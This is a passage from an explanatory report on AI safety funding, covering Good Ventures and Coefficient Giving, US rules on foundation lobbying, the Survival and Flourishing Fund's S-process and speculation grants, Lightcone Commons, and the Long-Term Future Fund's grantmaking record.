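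Other groups described their losses in a forum discussion, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, thought it had lost significant money for work on digital sentience, and though it had raised some elsewhere, it had no long-term commitments. The Navigation Fund, a foundation funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, took over much of the funding for work on insects and shrimp until the end of 2026. One shrimp charity had received 80% to 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy, so a cut that was small for Good Ventures could have closed it.

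### Conservative groups, and what changed in 2025

People in the same discussion disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy would fund anything on the political right. Habryka had said that it avoided anyone even close to right of centre, and that several people at or near Open Philanthropy had told him it was very hesitant to fund them. Others pointed to its grants for immigration policy at the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and to a 2021 grant for criminal justice work at the American Conservative Union. These grants show that it had no general rule against funding such groups in earlier years, but none of them concerned AI.

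One participant had an AI model search Open Philanthropy's published grants for 2024, and it found none to right-leaning political groups in the US. The same search for left-leaning groups returned mostly unconvincing examples, such as organisations that campaign for more housing. Open Philanthropy may have funded few openly partisan groups that year, or the model may have missed them.

Statements by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) are better evidence. On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures would now consider "a wider range of recommendations" in right-of-centre AI policy, which implies that the range had been narrower. Good Ventures also became open to work on digital minds and to some research on humanity's long-term future. It would judge the policy recommendations and the long-term research case by case. The next day, Open Philanthropy wrote that some conservative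 groups doing useful work on AI policy might still be a poor fit for Good Ventures.

Berger didn't mention the rationalist community, and two months later Lightcone still lacked most of its former institutional funders. By July 2026 relations had improved enough that Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) tentatively listed Moskovitz for about $5 million in a funding round Lightcone was organising. That money was for other groups, apart from a platform fee of up to 3% ($150,000).

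### What a foundation may pay for

Good Ventures is a private foundation, which in US law usually means a charity that gets its money from one family or company. If a private foundation pays for lobbying, it owes a 20% tax on the amount, and a further 100% if it doesn't correct the mistake in time. Lobbying means urging legislators to support or oppose particular legislation, or urging the public to contact them about it. Trying to change an agency's regulations doesn't count, so a foundation can pay experts to argue for stricter export rules on AI chips.

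Foundations can also pay for policy studies. A study may take a side on a bill if it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves and doesn't ask them to contact their representatives. Work like CSET's reports and briefings can qualify. Experts may also advise a legislative committee if it sends a written request.

A foundation may also support public charities that lobby, provided it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. If a $1 million project includes $200,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $800,000. The charity also has its own limit. Under the formula that many charities choose, one that spends $2 million a year can spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, and the limit for even the largest charity is $1 million.

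Groups usually register as 501(c)(4) organisations if they want to lobby more than the law allows charities to. A foundation may fund a charitable project at one of these groups, such as a study, if the foundation monitors how the group spends the money. It may not fund a campaign to pass a bill.

| Who is spending | Research and education | Lobbying | Supporting candidates | Can donors deduct gifts to it? |
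|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | No, with narrow exceptions | No | Yes |
| Public charity, a 501(c)(3) | Yes | Up to a limit | No | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | Yes | No limit | Yes, if it isn't the main activity | No |
| Individual | Yes | Yes | Yes, with limits on gifts to candidates | Not applicable |

The people behind a foundation can still fund politics with their own money. According to an excerpt in *New story about Dustin Moskovitz EA his meeting with Joe*, Moskovitz committed $20 million to groups backing Hillary Clinton in 2016, despite his reservations about anyone using large sums to influence elections. So the law allows the largest donors to fund AI lobbying, but they have to use money outside the foundation and make a personal political choice. This takes more of the attention that Moskovitz was trying to save. In 2024 he described his national political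 work as "a stressful side hustle" and worried about retribution for it.

### Is advocacy short of money?

Some effective altruists argued in 2026 that AI safety research had plenty of money but lobbying groups were still short of it, so individual donors should switch from 501(c)(3) to 501(c)(4) organisations. Foundations provide much of the field's money but can't pay for these groups' lobbying, and donor-advised funds generally can't either. Individuals can pay for it directly, and because few other sources can, their donations should achieve more there.

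One supporter of a halt to the most advanced AI development expected large donations from Anthropic's staff, but feared that these donors would favour technical research and avoid funding campaigns against AI companies, including their own employer. Anthropic itself has made political donations, but it is unlikely to fund a campaign to shut itself down.

Taxes weaken the case for giving to lobbying groups instead of research charities. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity, giving $100,000 to a research charity costs the same as giving $65,000 to a lobbying group. The lobbying group must then do more than 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

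Good research may also need more money. Scott Alexander named five organisations that could each use another $10 million in 2026, and three of them were research groups. Advocacy is also probably more likely to do harm than most research, because a clumsy campaign can turn one political party against the whole subject, and a badly designed law may be hard to repeal.

Nobody has published a count of good lobbying projects that lack money, or a comparison with the number of such projects in research. The legal argument shows that 501(c)(4) groups depend on fewer donors, but they may still have enough money. If only a few groups can lobby well, even a handful of donors could give them all the money they can use.

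### When the funder's name matters

A think tank's influence depends partly on who funds it. Coefficient Giving argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy from European ones. A Republican official might distrust even sound advice if a prominent supporter of Hillary Clinton had paid for it. Todd also reported that many think tanks outside the US were wary of appearing to be influenced by an American funder.

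Good Ventures can't solve this by giving anonymously, because US private foundations must list their grants in public tax filings. Pooling everyone's money in one fund wouldn't help much either, because the grants would still be made under a single name. This is one reason Coefficient usually advises other donors on their own grants instead of asking them to contribute to a central pool.

Many of Coefficient's top grantees want to get less than half of their money from any single source. Once a group reaches that limit, each $1 from another donor lets it accept about $1 more from Good Ventures. Coefficient calls this an implicit match, and it has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage groups to find more donors.

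A match like this is worth less than it seems, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. Suppose that its weakest grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and the group does v units. The outside dollar does v units directly and lets Good Ventures move a dollar from its weakest grant to the group, which gains another v − 1:

value of the outside dollar = v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

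If the group does 1.5 units of good per dollar, the outside dollar is worth 2 units, and if it does 3, the outside dollar is worth 5. The match adds nothing if the group does no more good per dollar than Good Ventures' weakest grant.

Finding new donors takes money too. Gooen pointed out that growing businesses often spend 20% to 60% of their costs on sales and marketing, whereas a nonprofit often gets a $200,000 grant for work that costs $200,000, which leaves nothing for fundraising. Funders who want their grantees to be more independent may therefore have to pay for fundraising as well.

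Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him for years from building systems that would help other donors choose grants. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought it natural for those donors to pay for such systems themselves. Moskovitz replied that he hadn't wanted to be the only large funder, and that when FTX's money arrived, he had thought others were joining. He accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost.

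Open Philanthropy had long planned to advise more donors once it was spending as much as Good Ventures wanted, and it was close to that point when Berger reviewed its work in March 2025. But most of the early growth in giving by these donors was for causes other than AI safety. When Open Philanthropy changed its name, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on its advice, mostly for global health.

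### Can outside donors do 2 to 5 times as much good?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving claimed, without publishing a calculation, that it could typically point outside donors to grants that were "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". Its four reasons were that Good Ventures leaves some excellent projects to others, many groups need a variety of funders, other donors can correct its blind spots, and the field as a whole needs more money.

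Coefficient is comparing outside donors' grants with Good Ventures' marginal grants, the last and weakest it would make, rather than with its average grant. Suppose Good Ventures' grants do between 1 and 5 units of good per dollar, with an average of 2.5. Its average grant is then 2.5 times as cost-effective as its marginal one. The claim could therefore be true even if outside donors choose no better than Good Ventures does on average.

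Implicit matches alone could also produce the whole range. By the formula, an outside dollar is worth 2 to 5 times as much as a marginal one if it goes to a group that has reached its limit and does 1.5 to 3 units of good per dollar. The multiplier would then come from the group's wish for independence, even if Good Ventures had not overlooked or refused anything.

Coefficient is the only source for the estimate and used it to attract donors who could give at least $250,000 a year. But it knows the grants on both sides of the comparison better than anyone else. Todd estimated from his round as a judge that groups Good Ventures wouldn't support faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher, which makes the lower half of Coefficient's range more plausible.

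Coefficient could test the claim by having independent researchers rank a mixed sample of its recommendations to outside donors and the weakest AI grants it made with Good Ventures' money, without telling them which were which. It could also say how much money outsiders can give before the advantage disappears. The amount matters because an opportunity to spend $10 million at five times the usual value is much less important than one to spend $500 million at twice the usual value.

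The advantage has probably shrunk since 2025. By Manifund's figures, money from funders other than Coefficient rises from about $157 million in 2025 to about $850 million in 2026, or 5.4 times as much, while Coefficient's total rises to 2.4 times as much. If doubling the money available halves the value of the next dollar, an advantage of 2 to 5 times would fall by more than half, to roughly 1 to 2 times. This calculation is crude because Coefficient's total includes other people's money, and because much of the new outside money won't go to the groups Good Ventures refuses, such as conservative think tanks.

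### How far Longview and Macroscopic fill the gaps

Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises people who give at least $1 million a year. The total it reports for reducing AI risk rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. If both figures count the same things, Longview directed $177 million in about six months. Because its clients usually make the grants themselves, a policy group can receive money from several donors under their own names. Longview also has a fund for work on digital minds, one of the areas that Good Ventures declined to fund in 2024.

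Macroscopic, formerly called Polaris Ventures, began in Switzerland in 2019. Its AI funding focuses on misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and how advanced AI systems might cooperate. This partly overlaps with Longview's digital minds fund. Macroscopic can also give European groups money that doesn't come from an American foundation.

Coefficient sometimes works alongside these funders. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that both Longview and Coefficient were recommending Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, to donors in their networks. So a grantmaker at Coefficient who likes a project that doesn't suit Good Ventures can still find money for it elsewhere. But one of these organisations usually has to notice a group first, because Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grants through their own research.

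Smaller donors can give through Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which about 2,000 people have used, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The fund looks for projects whose value is easy to explain to a wide range of donors. If 2,000 donors each spent ten minutes reading about a project, they would spend 333 hours in total, so a short explanation saves a lot of time. But this preference makes the fund less likely to support abstract mathematical research and projects that depend mainly on a founder's unusual talent. It also excludes politically sensitive work that some donors would dislike. Longview can still recommend such projects privately to a wealthy client willing to hear a longer argument.

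A new fund for a neglected subject may not support every approach to it. One commenter on the post about the Emerging Challenges Fund thought general efforts to build up the study of digital minds were almost worthless. He expected most new researchers to study whether today's AI systems are conscious, but he cared about which kinds of minds might fill the universe in the distant future.

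## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and its allocation algorithm

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can support groups that other funders refuse, such as Lightcone Infrastructure, partly because of how it makes decisions. It recruits a new panel of part-time judges for each round, and an algorithm combines their opinions so that a project can get money even if only one judge strongly supports it.

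### Jaan Tallinn's money

SFF began in 2019, and most of its money has come from Jaan Tallinn. His stated priorities include ways to restrict AI, such as certification of data centres, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to fund controls built into AI hardware and good uses of AI, for example in healthcare. His judges can choose projects well outside these priorities. Oliver Habryka, who helped design SFF's process, says Tallinn's giving has ranged from a campaign for the legal rights of rivers to longevity research.

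The totals below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for 2025, its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

| Year | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | $2.0m |
| 2020 | 2 | $5.4m |
| 2021 | 2 | $19.4m |
| 2022 | 2 | $18.1m |
| 2023 | 2 | $32.7m, plus $9.6m through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with other judges |
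| 2024 | 2 | $24.0m, including $4.1m for hardware controls |
| 2025 | 1 | $34.9m |

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts 89 organisations that received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million through a main round and three smaller rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. According to later figures from Manifund, Moskovitz is providing $29 million of an expected $64 million. Groups have long relied on SFF when Good Ventures turned them down, but about 45% of SFF's money now comes from the fortune behind Good Ventures.

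### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process. Each round has four to twelve judges, called recommenders. The "S" in S-process stands for simulation, because the judges can see how the money would be divided and change their minds before anything is final. Tallinn, Habryka, the AI researcher Andrew Critch and two others developed the process, according to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

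A judge draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve falls as the grant grows, because an organisation usually spends its first dollars on its most important needs. In 2021, judges set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between those points. They also rated the option of holding the money for a later round, and this rating served as each judge's funding bar.

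The algorithm then takes the judges in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). At each turn, it gives a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) to the applicant that the judge thinks would do the most good with it, given what that applicant already has. The judges look at the result, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting. The donor draws similar curves for the judges, and these curves determine how much money each judge directs. The donor can also change the final amounts.

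Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, have $600,000 to divide among a research group, a training course and a political campaign, and the donor trusts them equally. To keep the example short, the algorithm allocates $100,000 at a time. The table shows how much good per dollar each judge expects from each applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| | Research group | Training course | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
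| Ana | 10, 8, 6 | 9, 7, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 6, 5, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 7, 4, 1 |

1. Ana gives $100,000 to the research group (10).
2. Ben gives $100,000 to the campaign (7). The research group already has its first $100,000, and he values its second at only 5.
3. Ana gives to the course (9), which she now prefers to the research group (8).
4. Ben gives to the research group (5), because he values a second $100,000 for the campaign at 4.
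5. Ana gives to the course again (7), since a third $100,000 for the research group would be worth 6.
6. Ben gives to the campaign again (4), because he values a third $100,000 for either of the others at 3.

Each applicant gets $200,000, including the campaign that Ana thinks is worthless. If the fund averaged the two judges' values instead, the campaign's first $100,000 would score 3.5. The research group and the course would each have three uses for $100,000 that score at least 4, so they would get $300,000 each and the campaign would get nothing.

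If judges had a veto, Ana could also have stopped the campaign. In the S-process, she instead has to persuade Ben that he is wrong or persuade the donor to trust him less. If the donor let Ben direct only $100,000, the campaign would get $100,000.

Judges can try to exploit the method by hiding their support for a group they expect others to fund. Suppose two judges direct $100,000 each, and both want a popular group to get $100,000. If both are honest, they pay $50,000 each. If one pretends to think the group is worthless, the other pays the full amount, and the dishonest judge has an extra $50,000 for a favourite project. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and has judged four SFF rounds, thinks such tricks would be obvious. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he says SFF is good at shutting out people who attempt them.

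### What one supporter can do

This method makes a fund less likely to miss a good project whose value is hard to see. If each of twelve judges has a 20% chance of recognising such a project, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them will. But the method also helps bad projects that make a good impression. If such a project has a 10% chance of winning over each judge, there is a 72% chance that it will win over at least one.

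These figures assume that the judges form their opinions independently. In practice they discuss their disagreements, so a judge who likes a bad project may hear what is wrong with it. A judge who still likes it can waste only the money he or she directs.

In 2025, SFF assigned six judges to a main track, three to a "freedom" track concerned with preventing AI from concentrating power, and three to a "fairness" track concerned with using AI to help people who have little power. Every judge could support any eligible applicant. About a third of the grants drew money from only one track. Most of those were funded by either the freedom or the fairness track, so at most three judges chose to fund each one. The freedom judges supplied $1.56 million of the $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

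A judge who objects strongly to a grant can publicly disown it, and SFF marks the grant with an asterisk. In 2025 Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, was recommended for $667,000 despite two asterisks.

A group that every judge likes but none ranks first can get little money when judges take turns allocating it. In 2025 SFF added a simulated judge, whose curves were the average of the other judges' curves, and used it to allocate $3.6 million, about a tenth of the money. Nearly three quarters of FAR.AI's $919,000 came from the simulated judge. All three tracks had given FAR.AI something, but none had given it more than $170,000.

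Tallinn's choices had a larger effect than this adjustment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the freedom judges to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $14 million, or about $4.7 million each. The main-track judges averaged $2.5 million and the fairness judges $600,000. In Mowshowitz's 2021 round, the judge who directed the most money directed only about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

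The donor can also ignore the judges' recommendations. In 2023, Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT, although the recommendation from that year's second round was $223,000. The S-process gives many people a say in which projects get money, but the donor chooses them and decides how much each opinion counts. His preferences can therefore leave a project unfunded if he chooses no one who would support it.

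### Thirty hours for 200 applications

SFF tells judges to expect about 30 hours of work. At 30 hours each, the twelve judges of 2025 would have directed $34.3 million in 360 hours. That is about $95,000 an hour, roughly four times the rate of Coefficient's technical team that year. Scott Alexander pointed to SFF's part-time judges when he questioned Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers, but the judges' own accounts suggest that they are even shorter of time than Coefficient's are.

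Mowshowitz has always spent more than 30 hours on a round, and sometimes several times as much. The 2026 round had over 200 applications left after a first filter. He already knew many of the applicants and had better software than before, but he still felt "starved for time" and found it impossible to keep so many projects in his head. He remained positive about the process overall.

Another 2026 judge, whom colleagues call Zach, was much more critical in *SFF is very suboptimal*. SFF asked the judges to spend one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. Zach thinks he read none of the applications in full, and says judges often worked from AI summaries.

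An employee of Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs SFF, replied that the number of proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year. Judges had to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50, and they divided up the closer investigations. Even so, a judge who spent the entire 30 hours on those 50 would have had 36 minutes for each and no time for meetings.

Judges with so little time have to rely on what they already know about applicants. After his first round, in 2021, Mowshowitz said he thought judges mainly asked whether they knew and trusted a group, whether it had a track record, and whether anything about it made them uncomfortable. SFF has no formal connection with effective altruism, but most of the $9.6 million in that round went to organisations that openly identified with the movement. Mowshowitz, who isn't an effective altruist, worried that the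 process favoured insiders.

Zach adds that nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next, and that judges usually don't have the information professional grantmakers have collected. This exposes SFF to adverse selection. He also thinks judges pay too little attention to how soon a group will run out of money, and to whether Good Ventures would fund it anyway. If it would, an SFF grant may simply save Good Ventures money.

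The curves can also misrepresent what judges believe. One experienced judge's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with money beyond $1.7 million. The judge changed some of them after Zach objected. A commenter who thought they might have been that judge said the limit had made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of Zach's criticism.

Zach guesses that SFF's grants do more than half as much good as a better system could do with the same budget. If so, better evaluation could increase the fund's impact by up to 100%. But SFF now also refuses some good projects because it lacks money. In 2021, Mowshowitz thought the fund had more money than good projects it knew about, and that any judge given the whole budget would have handed back a large part of it. By 2026 the opportunities were so much better that he wanted his choices to get far more money than the round had,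 so some of the refused projects would have gone unfunded even if the judges had had plenty of time.

SFF also tried new eligibility rules in 2026. Zach says SFF intended some of them to stop advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money. He found the rules confusing and thought they wasted judges' time.

### Why applicants ask for more

The shape of the curves rewards applicants who ask for a lot of money. Suppose a judge values an applicant's first dollar at v₁, thinks it could use at most L dollars, and draws a straight line between the two. After the applicant has received x dollars, the next dollar is worth

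v₁ × (1 − x/L)

The algorithm keeps adding money until this falls to b, the value of the judge's next-best option. The grant is therefore

x = L × (1 − b/v₁)

If v₁ is 10 and b is 5, the applicant gets half of L. If a group needs $200,000 and says it can use no more than that, it gets $100,000. If it makes a credible case that it could use $400,000, it gets the $200,000 it needs. Judges can change the shape of the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought in 2021 that they corrected much too little.

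He also saw a risk that groups would grow for the wrong reasons. An organisation that has argued it can spend a large sum feels pressure to spend it, because donors may give less next time if it saves the money. Some judges in his round told groups that they didn't need to spend their grants soon.

Since 2025, applicants have also been able to request part of their funding as a matching pledge, which SFF pays only if other donors give too. The algorithm values a pledge more than an ordinary grant because it may bring in outside money. About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations were matching pledges. Zach called the system "a mess" and suspected that several judges had left the settings at their defaults, so their curves for pledges didn't reflect their views.

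### Speculation grants

SFF runs its main round once a year and announces decisions about five months after the deadline, so an applicant who just misses a deadline can wait about 17 months for a decision. SFF therefore lets trusted individuals, whom it calls speculators, approve grants between rounds. It had about 40 speculators in early 2025, with a combined budget of about $20 million, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. Any of them can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week. In April and May 2026 they approved more than $8 million in grants.

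These grants are advances on the next round. If a group gets $50,000 from a speculator and is later recommended for $120,000 in the round, SFF sends another $70,000. If the group is recommended for only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000. The Secure AI Project, for example, got $520,000 from speculators before it was recommended for $383,000 in the 2025 round.

SFF increases the budgets of speculators who choose good grants. In its example, Alice starts with $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, which leaves her $150,000. The judges later value the grant at $33,000, meaning that it did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar had matched the round's best dollar. Tallinn has set aside enough to multiply all such values by three, so Alice gets $99,000 back and her budget rises to $249,000. If the judges had valued the grant at $10,000, she would have got $30,000 back and her budget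 would have fallen to $180,000.

Speculators don't personally receive any of this money, but they gain more influence if they can predict what the judges will like. This gives them a reason to avoid a project they think is excellent but the judges will probably misunderstand. They can still back it and accept a smaller budget.

A speculation grant is also the normal way into the main round, even for a group that doesn't need money quickly. Over 95% of the applications that judges evaluated in past rounds had one. Judges can add other applications, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says this is rare. This filter saves a lot of work because one speculator can admit an applicant without involving twelve judges. But the judges will probably never see an application from a founder whom no speculator knows or notices. The 95% figure doesn't show how many applicants this happens to.

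### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Habryka launched Lightcone Commons to run the same basic method every three months with less work for everyone. Zach had hoped that SFF's donors would switch to Habryka's system if it turned out to be better. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other donors matched it. The other donors included Moskovitz, two anonymous donors, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

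Lightcone Commons calls its judges evaluators and lets them ignore applications outside the areas they know. They don't have to attend meetings, and applicants don't need a speculation grant. Habryka expects evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours on each round. The application has only four required sections, and Lightcone Commons has imported some applications from other funders, so those applicants don't have to start again. Employees at Survival and Flourishing Corp worry that making SFF's own form shorter would attract more careless applications. Lightcone Commons tries to handle these by having staff read and rate every application first.

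Donors can follow one or more evaluators, choose projects themselves, or bring their own advisers. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka estimates that a donor who already trusts an evaluator in the round needs only two or three hours, while finding one takes about 10 hours and choosing projects directly takes about 50. No donor can veto another's grant, and donors who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, a donor with $3 million and one with $1 million would pay $75,000 and $25,000 towards the first $100,000. If only the larger donor thinks the project should get $150,000, that donor pays the last $50,000 alone.

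Evaluators earn 2% of the money donors give on their recommendations. Someone who directs $2 million in a round earns $40,000, which should make it easier to spend enough time on the work. But the fee also gives evaluators a financial reason to recommend what donors already like, and to favor spending money now over holding it.

The new rules should help specialised projects, because an evaluator can study a few of them closely instead of skimming 200. They may be worse for projects in fields that no evaluator knows. At SFF, at least one judge is supposed to investigate every eligible application. Lightcone Commons has no such rule, so staff may be the only people who read some applications. One reader asked whether the staff's ratings would end up determining where the money goes.

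Lightcone Commons may give applicants rejected by SFF only a limited second chance. Of the seven evaluators Habryka had confirmed for the first round, four were also on SFF's public list of speculators: Habryka, Mowshowitz, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If they turned a project down at SFF because they thought it was weak, they will probably turn it down again.

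Lightcone Commons is more open to individuals and small projects than SFF. SFF can't support an independent researcher unless an established charity agrees to receive the money, while Lightcone Commons can arrange this itself. Its software can also handle very small grants. Habryka's team used it in 2023 for Lightspeed Grants, which made awards as small as $1,000. A donor can also give chosen people a budget to approve urgent grants on their own, much as SFF does with its speculators.

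Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and recommendations were due around 23 October. Habryka had expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million. By 1 November, Lightcone Commons was forecasting $45 million for 2026, although the second round wasn't due to finish until January 2027. Habryka hopes to run monthly rounds from early 2027, which he thinks would cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks.

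## The Long-Term Future Fund and small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund was spending the last of its money when it donated to Lightcone Commons' first round. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and closed in August 2026. By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $42,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). Most were between $5,000 and $200,000 and went to individuals or new projects. In a typical year the fund made 100 to 200 grants worth about $6 million in total. Roughly two thirds of its grants in 2023 concerned AI safety.

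The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in the small grants that funders tend not to make when staff are short of time, so its records are the best evidence of what happens when a funder does make them.

### Three hours per application

Until 2021 the fund ran three application rounds a year. Asya Bergal, who became chair that February, let people apply at any time. She thinks this brought in good projects that other funders never saw. The change also greatly increased the workload. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants. In the year to March 2023, as Bergal recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth $9.1 million. Most managers had other jobs and spent 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund.

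In a public question-and-answer session hosted by Zhang (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one manager estimated that this added up to about 1.5 full-time jobs. That would be 3,000 hours a year, or about 3.4 hours per application if divided among all applications and 11 per grant if divided among grants alone. The managers would have directed about $3,000 per hour of work, compared with $23,000 for Coefficient Giving's technical team in 2025.

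Evaluating some small grants took several people's time. For a $17,000 grant to an anonymous biosecurity researcher, fund manager Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch, asked an academic in the field for an opinion and then checked the academic's reasoning with another expert (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). The applicant had originally asked for a full year's stipend but found most of the money elsewhere during the evaluation.

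Open Philanthropy wasn't set up to do this work. The manager who made the staffing estimate guessed that its community-building team made about 400 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, or around 50 each. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 170 per full-time equivalent. The manager expected that if the fund's grantees had applied to Open Philanthropy instead, most would have waited many months or received a quick suggestion to try a fund like this one. A grantmaker who worked for both organisations estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. She warned readers not to treat a lack of Open Philanthropy funding as evidence that a project was weak.

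### How managers decided

Like the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, the fund scored applications from −5 to +5. One manager checked references, asked the applicant questions and gave the first score. The fund made the grant if the managers' average score was above its bar. The chair reviewed the decision, sometimes with outside advisers, and lawyers checked the grant before payment. By 2023 the fund had so many applications that usually only one manager examined each, and Bergal gave it a second look. She thought the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

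The fund's managers seldom calculated a grant's expected impact. Caleb Parikh, who ran the fund's parent group, EA Funds, guessed that they did so for 5% to 20% of grants. One manager described a quicker method in the discussion under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023). The manager compared each proposal with a grant that only just deserved funding. For example, a $60,000 proposal had to be better than three such grants of $20,000 each.

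When scores are averaged, a single manager can sometimes secure a grant or block it. Suppose the threshold for funding is 2.9. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3, so the proposal passes. If one of the managers who gave a 2 gives −2 instead, the average falls to 1.7 and the proposal fails. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, the person who gave the 5 could have funded the project anyway.

The fund tended to approve a grant when one manager was excited about it and the rest were neutral. In 2023 or early 2024, Alignment Ecosystem Development asked for $99,330 to maintain about 15 websites and other services for people interested in AI safety. The manager in charge strongly supported the grant. Two others studied it closely and doubted that it met the fund's standard, partly because they worried that poor websites would put newcomers off the field. The managers voted to approve it.

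### Good applications without money

The fund's published acceptance rates fell by about half in a year. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published the earlier figures in *April 2023*.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Money paid | $12.16m | $5.36m |
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Share accepted, leaving out quick rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

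The Long-Term Future Fund raised the average score it required for a grant from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, and to 2.9 the following summer. If it had used the 2.5 bar earlier in 2022, it would have refused 28% of the grants it made then. The collapse of FTX had sent more applicants to the fund while donors had less to give. In August 2023 the fund's managers thought applications were unusually numerous and strong.

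To show donors what extra money would buy, the managers ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list different budgets would reach. They then picked applications at random from each part of the list and combined them into fictional examples.

| Budget for six months | Score needed | What the extra money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study how advanced models fail ($55,000) |
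| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting models ($120,000); four months for a physics student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted master's graduate to work with a senior researcher ($75,000); a Spanish translation of Karnofsky's essays on AI ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year in a new research area for someone whose last grant had produced little ($85,000) |
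| $10 million | Lower than ever before | A master's degree in conflict and security ($75,000); travel to present a paper that the managers don't find especially important ($2,000) |

Projects further down the list aren't much cheaper. The main difference is weaker evidence that the applicant will do something important with the money. However, the examples include little information about the applicants, and the scores were precise only near the bar because managers didn't bother to distinguish excellent proposals from good ones. With $10 million, the managers thought they might look for new projects themselves instead of going that far down the list.

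A typical application near the funding bar came from a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to do independent research. The applicant had shown some interest and ability, but the managers didn't find the proposal compelling. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have been funded before November 2022 and narrowly rejected afterwards.

In November 2023 the fund published more fictional examples, this time to illustrate grants it had narrowly refused. They included six months' support for an experienced software engineer moving into AI safety ($50,000) and an immigration lawyer for a British policy researcher who needed a green card to work for the US government ($10,000). Parikh saw no sharp drop in quality from the grants just above the bar to these. A later list, *The grant decision boundary*, mixes narrow acceptances with narrow refusals, and one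 reader complained that they weren't labelled.

The managers had already evaluated these applications and lacked only the money to fund them. At an average of $38,000 each, another $1 million would have paid for about 26 more grants. Open Philanthropy supplied some of this money by giving $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million. It didn't want to commit to examining individual applications that the fund liked but couldn't afford. Donors used up the whole match, and by spring 2024 the fund's bar for grants had returned to about its early 2023 level.

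### How the early grantees did

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked what had become of grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The fund had recently changed managers and begun to make more speculative grants. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) records that an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications had closed, so the fund reopened them for two weeks and eventually gave $875,150 to 21 grantees.

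Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and compared what he found with the grant's goals. He kept the searches short and mostly didn't contact anyone. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
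| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

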